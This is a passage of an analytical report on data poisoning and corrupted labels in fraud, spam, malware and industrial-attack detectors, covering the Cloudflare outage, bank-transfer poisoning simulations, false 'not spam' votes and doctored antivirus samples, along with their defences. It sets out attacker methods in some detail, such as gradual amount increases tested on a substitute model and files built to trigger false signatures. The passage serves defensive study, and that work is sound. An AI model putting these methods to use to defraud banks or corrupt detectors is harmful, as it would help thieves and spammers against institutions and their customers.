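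### Errors on one proxy, zeros on the other

Cloudflare was also moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one. The new proxy crashed when it loaded the oversized file, so visitors saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

Normal scores run from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a human). According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, zero means "not computed". But a customer's rule that blocks every request scoring below 30 will also block requests that score zero. Customers on the old proxy who had rules against bots would therefore have blocked large numbers of people, while those who didn't use the score noticed nothing. This failure was also harder to recognise, because a website could seem to be working normally while turning visitors away.

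The outage is good evidence of how fast and how far an error can spread. A single query's output reached machines around the world within minutes, and the failure affected products unrelated to bots, such as a service companies use to log in their staff. Cloudflare's email filter temporarily lost access to a source of reputation data about internet addresses and detected spam less accurately.

The outage is much weaker evidence about poisoning. The extra rows duplicated genuine features, and nobody had inserted a false value. A careful attacker would keep the file at its normal size so that the proxies kept running, and the outage doesn't show whether Cloudflare would have caught that. It also didn't test what happens when models are retrained. Cloudflare had earlier said that its data scientists used logged detections to develop new models, so the zeros could conceivably have ended up in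 training data, but its account of the outage mentions no such effect.

### Diagnosis and recovery

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a very large denial-of-service attack. The outage didn't look like an internal fault, because the network kept recovering, and there had been a recent series of large attacks. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time, so some of the team thought somebody was attacking both.

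| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Failures begin (Cloudflare's account gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | Engineers start to investigate, at first concentrating on a data-storage service |
| 13:05 | They switch that service and the staff login product to an older version of the proxy, which reduces the damage |
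| 13:37 | Confident that the Bot Management file is the trigger, they work on restoring an earlier version |
| 14:24 | They stop producing and distributing new files, and successfully test an old one |
| 14:30 | A correct file goes out worldwide, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Once the engineers had found the cause, they put a known good file into the distribution system and restarted the proxy. If a corrupted feature had already reached a model's training data, they would also have had to find the affected examples and retrain the model. Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks users' input.

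Some customers didn't wait for the repair. From about 11:48, ThousandEyes saw companies redirect visitors straight to their own servers, which made their websites available again but left them without Cloudflare's protection against bots. The social network X switched at around 13:40 and returned to Cloudflare the next day, and some other companies also stayed away for 24 hours or more. Krebs on Security (2025), a cybercrime news site, listed questions for companies that had bypassed Cloudflare, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether there was a plan to undo them.

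## Fraud detection: retraining on transactions the system accepted

Cloudflare ended its outage by replacing a bad file with a good one. A bank whose model accepts a fraud may never learn of the mistake, because a fraud that nobody reports is treated as a legitimate payment when the model is next retrained.

### Where fraud labels come from

Analysts supply the quickest labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, who worked with the payment company Worldline, describe analysts who call the cardholder about an alerted payment and record the answer. The analysts typically check the card's other recent payments too, so one alert can expose earlier frauds that the model missed. But they have time for only a few alerts a day and must choose the riskiest. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect that analysts would ignore requests to check payments that were probably legitimate, even if the answers would improve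 the model more.

Cardholders supply further fraud labels when they dispute payments, and some check their statements much sooner than others. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, follows complaint statistics from Brazil's central bank. It puts 35% of reports in a fast group, with a median delay of 20 minutes, and the rest in a slow group, with a median of five days. Complaints don't always lead to a fraud label. Customers contest 0.030% of Pix transactions, and fewer than one in five of those (0.0056% of all transactions) end in an accepted claim. *PixSim* leaves out frauds that nobody reports, because the statistics don't cover them.

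All other payments count as legitimate after a wait, which is 60 days at Pellow and a month in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' example. This is correct for nearly all of them. But suppose a million of Pellow's payments include 1,000 frauds, of which the company catches 700, cardholders report 200 and nobody notices 100. Those 100 go into the training data as legitimate payments. Scattered among almost a million honest ones, they would probably do little harm. But if they all went to one new online shop with only 20 honest payments, five out of six payments labelled legitimate for that shop would be frauds, and the next model could well learn that the shop was safe.

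### What late and missing labels do to a model

If the delay in labels doesn't depend on the model's decisions or on the labels themselves, a company's estimate of its model's accuracy is out of date but not biased. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that bias appears when either one affects which labels the company sees. Both do in fraud detection. Analysts see only the payments the model flags, and a fraud can be labelled within an hour, while an honest payment that raised no alert is labelled only after the full waiting period.

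Manapat describes a team that trains a second model a year after the first, with the same features and method, and finds that it performs much worse. The main cause is that the first model has been blocking fraud all year, so the second has few examples of it to learn from. Manapat says that changes in fraudsters' behaviour couldn't account for such a large drop. Accepting a random 5% of suspect payments restores some examples, but each one then has to count as 20 in training, so any mistake in its label also counts 20 times.

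Dal Pozzolo and colleagues propose training one model on recent verdicts from investigators and another on older labels, then averaging their scores, so that the older labels don't swamp the recent ones. They tested this on more than 75 million card payments and found it effective. It also gives each verdict more influence. If Pellow had 10,000 recent verdicts and a million older labels, and gave the two models equal weight, an average verdict would count roughly 100 times as much as an average older label. Someone who can mislead analysts therefore affects the more influential set, while a thief whose payments never raise an alert mostly affects the older labels.

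*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time before labels arrive the "blind period". Banks must test and approve a new model before using it, which adds to the delay. They can watch for unusual changes in incoming payments during this time, but fraudsters exploit the delay by keeping their payments statistically similar to legitimate ones.

Fraud labels can be incomplete. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) examined 20 accounts that its detection method had flagged but that were missing from a list of known fraudsters. The platform had since deactivated all 20, many of them under later fraud cases, and its case notes pointed to payment fraud. A model trained on the original list would have learned from these accounts as examples of honest ones.

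### An attack on six simulated detectors

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested whether a thief could exploit this kind of retraining. To their knowledge, it was the first study of poisoning attacks in fraud detection.

The researchers used two sets of transfers from an Italian bank, one from 2012–13 and one from 2014–15. Experts had checked the legitimate transfers by hand. The bank had few records of real fraud, so the researchers added artificial frauds until fraud made up about 1% of the data. The later set had about 476,000 transfers, including roughly 4,850 frauds, of which at most 627 were real. The simulated bank trained its models on the later set, and the attacker used the earlier one.

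The attacker has stolen the login details of 30 randomly chosen customers or infected their devices. He can see their past transfers and send money in their names. He chooses the number, timing and size of his transfers, but he can't set the labels or the aggregated features directly.

The attacker studies a victim's habits and drafts transfers to match. He scores the drafts with a substitute model he has trained to imitate the bank's. If the substitute flags a transfer, he lowers the amount and tries again, giving up when the amount is too small to be worthwhile. He sends only the transfers that pass. The bank freezes the victim's account if its own model flags a transfer, and otherwise adds the transfer to its training data as legitimate.

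After the bank retrains, the attacker repeats the process with larger amounts and more transfers. In the "greedy" version he aims to raise amounts by 175% per round, and in the "conservative" version by 75%. A "medium" version lies between them.

Paladini and colleagues gave the attacker one of three levels of knowledge about the bank's fraud detection system. With no knowledge of it, he has only some of the victims' past transfers. With partial knowledge, he also knows the bank's features and retraining schedule. With full knowledge, he has an exact copy of the bank's model. The researchers consider full knowledge hardly achievable in practice but useful for estimating the worst case.

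### What the attacker stole

The researchers tested six detectors against every combination of strategy, knowledge and retraining schedule, and averaged the results of three simulations of each. The random forest and XGBoost models combine many decision trees. The active-learning system pairs a random forest with a neural network that looks for unusual transfers. The table gives total thefts from all 30 victims under the greedy strategy, with retraining every two weeks.

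| Detector | Stolen with no knowledge | Victims whose accounts the bank froze | Stolen with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €62,549 | 84% | €279,612 |
| Random forest | €65,107 | 91% | €347,093 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 70% | €871,092 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | 71% | €468,046 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60% | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | 57% | €1,029,231 |

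The percentages apply to the attacker with no knowledge. The attacker with full knowledge was never caught, because he could test every transfer on a copy of the bank's model before sending it.

Across all the tests in which the attacker had no or partial knowledge, the bank eventually flagged a fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims. (Paladini and colleagues' summary gives 55% to 91%, but one result in their tables is lower.) The attacker still stole an average of €41,995 to €388,342 per attack, or about €1,400 to €12,900 from each of the 30 customers. The median time before the bank caught a fraudulent transfer ranged from under three days to 16 days, depending on the detector and strategy.

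The attacker's substitute model worked even when it differed from the bank's. It rejected about nine in ten of his draft transactions, and the bank's models accepted between 49% and 83% of the rest. Partial knowledge of the bank's system didn't consistently help him, so a bank would gain little protection from this attack by keeping its features and retraining schedule secret.

The two detectors that lost the least money to attackers with no knowledge of the system also wrongly flagged the most legitimate transfers. In ordinary testing, the active-learning system flagged 9.4% of legitimate transfers and the random forest 7.3%, compared with 4.4% to 5.0% for the other four. Their resistance may come partly from flagging transfers more readily, rather than from the type of model. All six would be expensive to run, since only 12% to 21% of the transfers they flagged were frauds.

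### Retraining every week or every two weeks

Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference overall between weekly and two-weekly retraining. The main exception was the neural network facing an attacker with full knowledge. The attacker stole between €728,843 and €913,697 when the network retrained weekly, compared with €461,355 to €555,422 when it retrained every two weeks.

More frequent retraining may have caused that exception by letting the frauds influence the model sooner. Another possible explanation is that the attacker starts a new round after each retraining, so the weekly schedule gave him about eight chances to raise his demands in two months instead of four. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the other five detectors showed no such increase.

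On both schedules, the simulated bank retrained on accepted transfers within two weeks, whereas Pellow leaves out the latest 60 days. The simulated attack lasted two months, so it would have been almost over before any of its frauds reached Pellow's training data. The simulated victims never complained, and the bank learned of a fraud only if its model flagged it. In reality, some customers would notice the missing money, and their reports would give the bank correct labels. Paladini and colleagues also don't describe the bank relabeling a victim's earlier transfers after catching one fraud, as Worldline's investigators might.

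### How much of the loss comes from poisoning

When the bank accepts a fraudulent transfer, the attacker gets the money whether or not the bank retrains the model. The transfer can also immediately raise the victim's transaction averages, so the same model scores a larger transfer the next day as less unusual. Retraining may then teach the model to accept similar transfers, and only this last effect is model poisoning.

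Paladini and colleagues didn't measure the effects separately. They could have run the same attack against a bank that never retrained, or one that left the accepted frauds out of retraining but still counted them in its features. The extra money stolen from the ordinary bank would have shown how much poisoning contributed.

The published figures suggest that its contribution may have been small. When the attacker had no or partial knowledge, false "legitimate" examples made up between 0.011% and 0.024% of all transfers, or about 55 to 114 out of 476,000. Thefts grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week, depending on the setting, but the attacker was deliberately raising his amounts and the victims' averages were rising too. Retraining twice as often had no consistent effect, which also suggests a small contribution, although a model can be poisoned on either schedule.

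Lunghi and colleagues argue that companies process so many payments that even numerous fraudsters working in parallel would find it extremely hard to affect a model's training, so they consider evasion the more serious threat. Their argument is convincing for attempts to degrade a whole model, but less so for an attack on a few customers, who may have unusual habits and few similar transfers in the data. In the earlier example, 100 frauds could change how Pellow's model treated one small shop without noticeably affecting the model's overall accuracy.

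### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence meant to anticipate the attack. The bank first trains a model as usual on data it trusts. It then takes some random legitimate transfers and keeps their amounts and times, which a careful thief can imitate, but changes details that are harder to copy, such as the recipient's account, the customer's internet address and the session. In one example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account, confirmed by text message, becomes a transfer of the same amount to a Spanish account, through another internet provider and without confirmation.

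The bank runs these artificial frauds through its model and keeps only those the model accepts. It puts them into the training data with the label "fraud", in place of the original transfers, and trains the final model. It repeats this whenever it retrains.

The defence worked well for most detectors. Averaged over the three strategies, the amount stolen by an attacker with no knowledge fell by 99% for XGBoost, 93% for the random forest and 91% for the support vector machine. It fell by 75% for logistic regression and 57% for the neural network, but only 6% for the active-learning system. In one test of that system, the amount stolen rose by 31.89%, from €46,622 to €61,491. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 31.89% as the smallest reduction. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the bank's model and the defence, losses fell by 18% to 84%, but the bank still never caught the attacker.

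The defence helped mostly by stopping the first attempts, before the attacker could poison anything. It was less effective at catching later transfers once the first had succeeded. In one test of the support vector machine, the weekly growth of thefts roughly tripled even though the total fell by 68%. Paladini and colleagues think the model was learning to accept the attacker's transfers. The growth figure is uncertain, however, because the bank caught frauds against 86 of the 90 victims across the three simulations, leaving few cases to measure.

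False positives rose by between 13% and 83% of their original number, depending on the detector. A model that wrongly flags 5% of honest transfers produces 50,000 false positives per million, so the defence would add between about 6,700 and 41,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often such attacks happen, which a bank can't learn from a simulation.

The defence also depends on features the thief can't imitate. If malware lets him act through the victim's own device, his transfers can have her usual internet address and session. Paladini and colleagues based their artificial frauds on stolen login details and excluded this kind of hijacking. They also assume that the original training data is clean, so a bank already under attack couldn't rely on the method without first checking its records.

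Two existing defences did little. Filters that remove unusual training examples gave no consistent benefit, because the attacker had designed the transfers to look ordinary. Adversarial training, a technique from image recognition that adds slightly altered examples to the training data, reduced losses for the neural network by 4% when the attacker had partial knowledge and 6% when he had full knowledge, but increased them by 13% when he had none.

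### Larger thefts from fewer victims

Ventura's master's thesis at the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2021–22), improved on an early version of the attack by Paladini's co-author Monti. Ventura combined several models into one substitute and let the attacker change more details of each transfer. He tested eight detectors over up to eight weeks, with 15 victims per attack instead of 30.

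With full knowledge and a cautious strategy, Ventura's attacker stole from about €975,000 to more than €2.5 million through transfers within Italy. Monti's attacker stole at most €750,000 from twice as many victims. Transfers abroad, which look more suspicious, brought in only €70,000 to €175,000, compared with a maximum of €220,000 for Monti. With partial knowledge, the detection rate was between zero and 50%, whereas it was always above 58% in the earlier work. With no knowledge, the attacker could go unnoticed for more than 30 days with domestic transfers and for three to 30 days with foreign ones.

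Ventura found that raising only the amounts worked better than sending more transfers, which was riskier. The advantage was clearest for foreign transfers and for detectors that retrained every two weeks, so a bank shouldn't assume that retraining less often makes it safer. The thesis shows that a better-designed attack can steal more than the amounts reported in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. But much of Ventura's improvement came from choosing transfers that evade detection, so the larger sums don't show that poisoning has become more powerful.

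### When only data without alerts enters training

Evidence that gradual poisoning can work is clearer for the industrial attack detectors mentioned earlier. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) examines a neural network that learns the normal pattern of a plant's sensor readings and raises an alert if the readings stay too far from that pattern. The operator retrains the network on recent data, excluding anything that raised an alert.

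This exclusion should keep obvious attacks out of the training data, but it doesn't stop small changes. Suppose an attacker controls a water-level sensor and wants to report that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the pumps keep running and the tank overflows. A sudden false reading would raise an alert, so he starts with a value between the normal reading and the one he wants, and takes a smaller step if that would still raise an alert. Once the detector has retrained on the altered data, he can move the reading further.

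Kravchik and colleagues tested this method on seven simulated attacks, using data from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore. They varied how many readings the detector examined together, which gave 28 combinations. The attacker succeeded in 25 of them, using between 1 and 39 altered stretches of data. A more complicated method that calculated each change succeeded in 20.

Making the detector examine longer sequences usually forced the attacker to add more false data. Lowering the alert threshold had the same effect and stopped some attacks altogether. On this plant's data, the threshold could fall to a quarter of its usual value without causing false positives. A payment company could lower its threshold much less, because its honest customers behave less regularly than a water tank and many of them would trigger alerts.

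This experiment isolates poisoning better than the bank simulations do, since the attacker succeeds only if an attack that would normally raise an alert passes after retraining. But unlike a card thief, he knew every detail of the detector and controlled one of the few sensors it modelled. In tests on artificial signals, he often needed several times as much false data as the original training set contained. Someone who controls a sensor can supply that much given enough time, whereas the thief in Paladini and colleagues' simulation supplied well under one transfer in a thousand.

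### Fraud poisoning since 2025

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which the attacker changes the labels themselves. The poisoning cut the share of frauds an insurance-fraud model caught from 88% to 47%, and the model's accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, cites this result as evidence that flipping 5% of labels can severely impair fraud detection.

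Flipping 5% of labels is a lot when fraud is rare. If 8% of claims are fraudulent and an attacker flips 5% of labels at random, nearly four in ten of the examples marked "fraud" will be honest claims. That 5% is also more than 200 times the largest share of poisoned transfers that Paladini and colleagues' attacker achieved without full knowledge. Their attacker couldn't set labels at all. Flipping them would probably require an insider or someone who had broken into the insurer's records.

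The reported figures are also inconsistent. The accuracy, detection rate and F1-score (a measure that combines missed frauds and false alarms) from before the attack imply that about 8% of the test claims were fraudulent, while those from after the attack imply about 20%. Either the test data changed or at least one number is wrong, so the fall from 88% to 47% is weak evidence of how much damage the flipped labels did.

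Changes in payment systems may matter more to Pellow than this experiment does. *PixSim* assumes that complaints open after a median of 63 seconds under the rules that apply to Pix from 2026. Faster complaints could let a bank correct a label before it next retrains its model, and perhaps recover the money, but they don't help with frauds that the victim doesn't notice.

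## False labels from user reports and shared malware verdicts

Spammers and malware authors have more influence over labels than the thief in Paladini and colleagues' simulation, who could move money but could not label his own transfers. This is because email providers and antivirus companies get many of their labels from outside sources. Anyone with an email account can mark a message as "not spam", and anyone can upload a file to a shared malware-scanning service.

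### Voting "not spam"

A user who moves a message out of the junk folder gives the email provider information about both the message and its sender. According to Virus Bulletin (2010), a security-industry publication, many filters use such reports to learn what spam looks like and to maintain lists of good and bad senders.

Honest users seldom report messages as "not spam" because they seldom look in their junk folders. Suppose a spammer sends an advertisement to 200,000 mailboxes, 2,000 of which are his own, and the filter puts every copy in the junk folder. Twenty honest recipients report it as not spam, and so do all 2,000 of the spammer's accounts. His accounts make up 1% of the mailboxes but send 99% of the reports. The provider can't tell whether the other recipients agreed with the filter or never saw the message.

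Microsoft alleged such a scheme in a June 2010 lawsuit. It said the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). Virus Bulletin reported that an associate of the main defendant replied that the messages weren't spam, since many users had moved them to their inboxes, but if Microsoft was right, the defendants had manufactured that evidence.

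Spammers have also used hijacked accounts to cast false "not spam" votes. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) found automated programs doing this in four months of votes at a large webmail provider. The false votes let the spammers' IP addresses keep sending for longer. The paper's detection method, which looks for clusters of accounts, identified 1.1 million that might be compromised. It wrongly flagged 0.17% of honest accounts.

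Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam to Gmail as legitimate. The four or more large attempts of winter 2017–18 were therefore part of a longer campaign. He doesn't say how many accounts took part or whether any more spam reached inboxes. Gmail combines a reputation system with several classifiers, so votes that mislead one component may not change what happens to a message. Providers can also limit how much any one reporter contributes to the training data.

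False reports can also hurt honest senders. Groups use them in a similar way to get people's posts removed from social networks. Bursztein mentions a black-market advertisement that discussed how to "use Google" against a competitor.

### Training a filter to reject good mail

An attacker can make a spam filter reject legitimate mail without labelling any messages. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, and the organisation correctly labels those messages as spam.

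SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. If a word appears in a share *s* of the spam and a share *h* of the legitimate mail, its score is s/(s + h), before an adjustment for how many messages contain it. In a mailbox with 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, a project name that appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam scores 0. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the name, it appears in 2% of the spam but only 0.2% of the legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.91. If those messages also contain a common word that had appeared in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, that word's score rises only from 0.09 to 0.23.

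The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of a message's most telling words. By default, it labels the message spam if the combined score is above 0.9 and "unsure" if it is between 0.15 and 0.9.

In the broadest version of the attack, each message contains a whole dictionary. A word list from online discussion groups was the most effective realistic option because it included slang and common misspellings. When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. At 2% of the training mail, the attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined, so a check on message length might well have caught them.

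A second version of the attack targets a single message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who tries to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that contains the rival's name, products and staff. With 300 attack messages and a 5,000-message mailbox, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target message changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) describes how an attacker could use a similar method to make voters' spam filters silently suppress mail from an online voting system.

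The researchers also tried a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards messages that make it noticeably worse. It caught every dictionary message and kept all 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't distinguish the contractor's messages from other spam, because they did no visible harm until the rival's bid arrived.

### How one wrong verdict reached 22 other engines

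Antivirus companies exchange labels, partly through VirusTotal, a website that scans each uploaded file with dozens of antivirus engines and shares the results with the companies. A verdict usually includes a malware family name, which can be used to trace a mistake from one company to the next.

In March 2010 the antivirus company Panda Security published a harmless program that let customers check whether their software could reach Panda's servers. Panda had set the servers to flag the program. On 20 March an engine made by Kaspersky, a competitor, began to identify it as a version of Bredolab, an unrelated malware family. By 15 May another 22 engines on VirusTotal had flagged the program, and 14 of them called it Bredolab. Two repeated Kaspersky's code for the version, "djl".

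The shared name is better evidence of copying than the number of engines that flagged the file. Several engines might independently flag a small, unusual program, but they would be very unlikely to all assign it to the same wrong malware family. Kaspersky withdrew its verdict by early June, but a reader of Panda's post reported rescanning the file later and finding that 18 products still flagged it.

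Kaspersky itself had drawn attention to this problem two months earlier. Its *On the way to better testing* first describes an experiment by a German computer magazine. The magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to falsely flag it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it. In January 2010, Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 clean files and falsely flagged ten of them. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies flagged those ten. Some reports of the test mention only the ten files that Kaspersky flagged.

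Those other ten files could have shown, by comparison, how many companies would flag such files without Kaspersky flagging them first, but Kaspersky's account gives no result for them. Kaspersky concedes that overcautious detection rules probably caused some of the false verdicts, and that its own products had sometimes followed other companies' verdicts.

ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a response from a rival that hadn't flagged the files, adds that several companies flagged only one or two of them. ESET also noticed that at least two products had reportedly begun to flag an unrelated beginner's program built with the same software tools, possibly as a side effect. If the experiment caused this, the false labels had changed a general rule as well as the verdicts on ten files. Kaspersky later maintained that the experiment couldn't have caused false positives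 because the files were useless to anyone.

A second Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a similar test in about 2012 without planting a false verdict. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told it they were clean. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and half of all the products flagged them a week later. This is one executive's recollection of a test on apparently two files, but it suggests that an ordinary false positive can spread the same way as a deliberate one.

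### Why companies copied, and how to count their votes

Copying verdicts saves work, but Kaspersky blamed the practice mainly on product tests. Magazines wanted cheap tests with huge numbers of files, more than the testers could check, so the testers relied partly on other products' verdicts. A company that correctly didn't flag a harmless file could lose marks if enough of its competitors had flagged it, and copying their mistake would improve its score. Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement with ESET, said the problem seriously biased comparative tests and recommended smaller, properly checked sets of files.

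ESET described one test that accepted a file as malicious if four or more engines flagged it. This rule is less reliable when the engines' verdicts aren't independent. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets labelled with the help of antivirus verdicts, found 11 products that used BitDefender's engine to varying degrees. One mistake in that engine could therefore cause four or more products to flag a harmless file. Some products also share an owner. Two of the 14 engines that labelled Panda's file Bredolab were editions of McAfee, and both applied the label on the same day.

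*ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus verdicts into a single label, counts products as one vote when they agree and are known to be linked by common ownership, acquisitions, licences or sharing agreements. A company that quietly copies a competitor therefore still gets a separate vote. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes an earlier study that looked for quiet copying by scanning 14,000 malware samples every day for more than a year. The researchers observed which engines changed their verdicts to match others and concluded that copying was widespread in the industry.

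### Doctored files, 2012–13

An antivirus company can easily plant a false verdict, but an outsider has to trick an engine into producing one. Somebody tricked the engines of several companies this way.

On 6 March 2013, somebody fed hundreds of specially made files into Microsoft's automated systems. The next day, the company's antivirus software began flagging an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson program and a small utility as malicious. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours.

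*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), the slides from the same talk, explains how this worked. The attacker inserted fragments of signatures, the patterns that antivirus products search for, into a part of clean program files that holds data such as icons. He uploaded about 300 of these files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's address. Many companies passed the files on and wrote signatures for them. Microsoft's system classified them as disguised malware and automatically wrote its own signature, but based it on code that the doctored file shared with the genuine program. The signature therefore matched the genuine program on customers' computers. A partner company that had copied a signature also produced a false positive.

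This attack is unusually good evidence because it spans several stages of a pipeline. A stranger's upload led to an automatic rule, which blocked legitimate software on a very large number of computers. The failed system wrote signatures rather than retraining a statistical model, so the case doesn't show how a model would have responded to the same files.

A second wave began in late April 2013 and was still going on when Batchelder and Jia spoke in October. It consisted of about 2,000 meaningless files, apparently built to exploit a type of Microsoft signature that identified files by a short checksum. Because different files can have the same checksum, the attacker could make a junk file that matched a genuine program, wait for Microsoft to write a signature for the junk, and get the genuine program flagged too. Microsoft nearly issued one such false positive. It then began to require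 a match on a longer code that is much harder to duplicate.

Two of the doctored files also turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, a testing laboratory. Antivirus companies had given the files to services that collect malware, and those services had passed them on to the laboratory. Products that correctly ignored the files therefore risked losing marks.

Other companies had similar experiences. In a statement published by VentureBeat, Eugene Kaspersky said his company's products had wrongly flagged software from the games platform Steam and two other companies in November 2012. For several months before that, the company had repeatedly received slightly modified copies of legitimate files through VirusTotal and other channels. A former technology chief at the antivirus company AVG told Reuters that bad samples had arrived in waves, usually four times a year, for about four years until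 early 2013.

### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky had tricked rivals into flagging clean files. They said it had done so on and off for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013, and that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks partly to punish companies he thought were copying his products. The technique they described resembled the attack on Microsoft. They said engineers added bad code to a common program and sent the result anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rivals would flag the original as well.

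Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". The company said that its only such experiment was the one it made public in 2010, and that it had been a victim itself in 2012. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the doctored printer files. Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit because he thought it more important to fix a system in which companies trusted one another's data. Leading antivirus companies discussed the incidents privately in October 2013 but did not establish who was responsible.

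### Mislabelled malware in a model's training data

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* tests how false labels affect a malware detector that learns from incoming files. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz used 12,500 Windows programs, half of them malicious. They trained the detector on 40% of the files, kept 20% for the final test, and split the rest between a stream of incoming files and a training set for a filter.

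The simulated attacker doesn't know the company's model, but he knows roughly which features it uses and trains a substitute on public data. He alters malicious programs without changing what they do, either by adding entries to the import table (the list of outside functions a program uses) or by adding whole sections copied from harmless programs. The researchers put the altered malware into the training data with the label "harmless", retrained the detector once and tested it on the files they had kept back.

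| Alterations to each file | Mislabelled share | Malware caught | Harmless files flagged | ROC AUC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.992 | 0.60 |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.992 | 0.79 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.993 | 0.67 |
| 8 imports and 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.992 | 0.70 |

The smallest alteration harmed the detector most, even though it came with the smallest share of mislabelled files. The detector missed 140 of every 1,000 malicious programs instead of 53.

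Part of that drop comes from a shifted threshold, because false positives also fell, from 32 to 9 per 1,000 harmless programs. ROC AUC, the probability that the model gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one, barely changed. The poisoned model still ranked files about as well, but flagged them only at a higher score. Lowering the threshold would have recovered some of the missed malware, though Dolejš and colleagues don't report how much.

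The researchers set the threshold to target a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which may explain the shift. Malware labeled "harmless" counts as a false positive whenever the model flags it, so using such files to choose the threshold pushes it up. This would also explain why subtle changes did more harm, since lightly altered malware still looks like malware and so gets high scores. The researchers instead suggest that lightly altered files lie closer to the boundary between the two classes. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If the first is, a company could avoid much of the damage by setting its threshold on a small set of files that people have checked.

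When the altered files went into training with the correct label, performance held steady. The attack therefore depends on somebody mislabelling the files, and the researchers supplied the wrong labels themselves. The most harmful version of the attack, which added two imports, changed the verdict of the attacker's substitute model on only 2.9% of malicious files, compared with 50.8% for the heaviest alterations. That version would seldom fool a company that used a similar model to label new files, but the company could still get wrong labels in other ways, such as from a supplier that had made a mistake.

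Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned a detector with altered files that apparently kept their true labels, and found small effects. In their larger experiment, altered files made up 10% of the training set. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 83.9% of malware when the altered files were harmless programs made to look malicious, and 86.1% when they were malware made to look harmless. A smaller experiment is hard to interpret because the detector caught only 62.4% of malware before any poisoning, and several of the poisoned versions did slightly better.

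### A filter for incoming files

Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter that checks files before they enter the training data. Its three models analyze a file's bytes, its text and libraries, and its structure. The company accepts a file for training only if all three models agree on it, and can send the others to analysts.

The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, which had eight added imports and eight added sections. The structural model alone stopped 94.2%, while the other two stopped 25.0% and 18.4%. The files with two added imports did far more damage, but the researchers don't report how many of those the filter stopped. They write that added imports are easy to detect from a file's structure, but the result for heavily altered files may not hold for these subtler changes.

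The filter also kept only 84.5% of the clean data. The files it rejects are probably unusual ones, which might have been the most useful for training a detector. Rejecting 15.5% of the estimated 560,000 new malware samples a day mentioned earlier would leave analysts about 87,000 files a day to examine.

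## Alert queues and analyst review

No team could open 87,000 files a day, so if a filter forwards that many for review, most will go unexamined. Fraud teams face the same limit on a smaller scale, so they have to choose which alerts to read. Their verdicts later shape the models and rules that produce the alerts.

### When the queue outgrows the team

Suppose, using invented figures, that Pellow handles 100,000 transactions a day, 50 of them fraudulent, and that every transaction its model flags becomes an alert. The model detects 40 of the frauds (80%) and wrongly flags about 500 honest payments (0.5%). Pellow's analysts can review 600 alerts a day, so they have time for all of these, about 540 in total.

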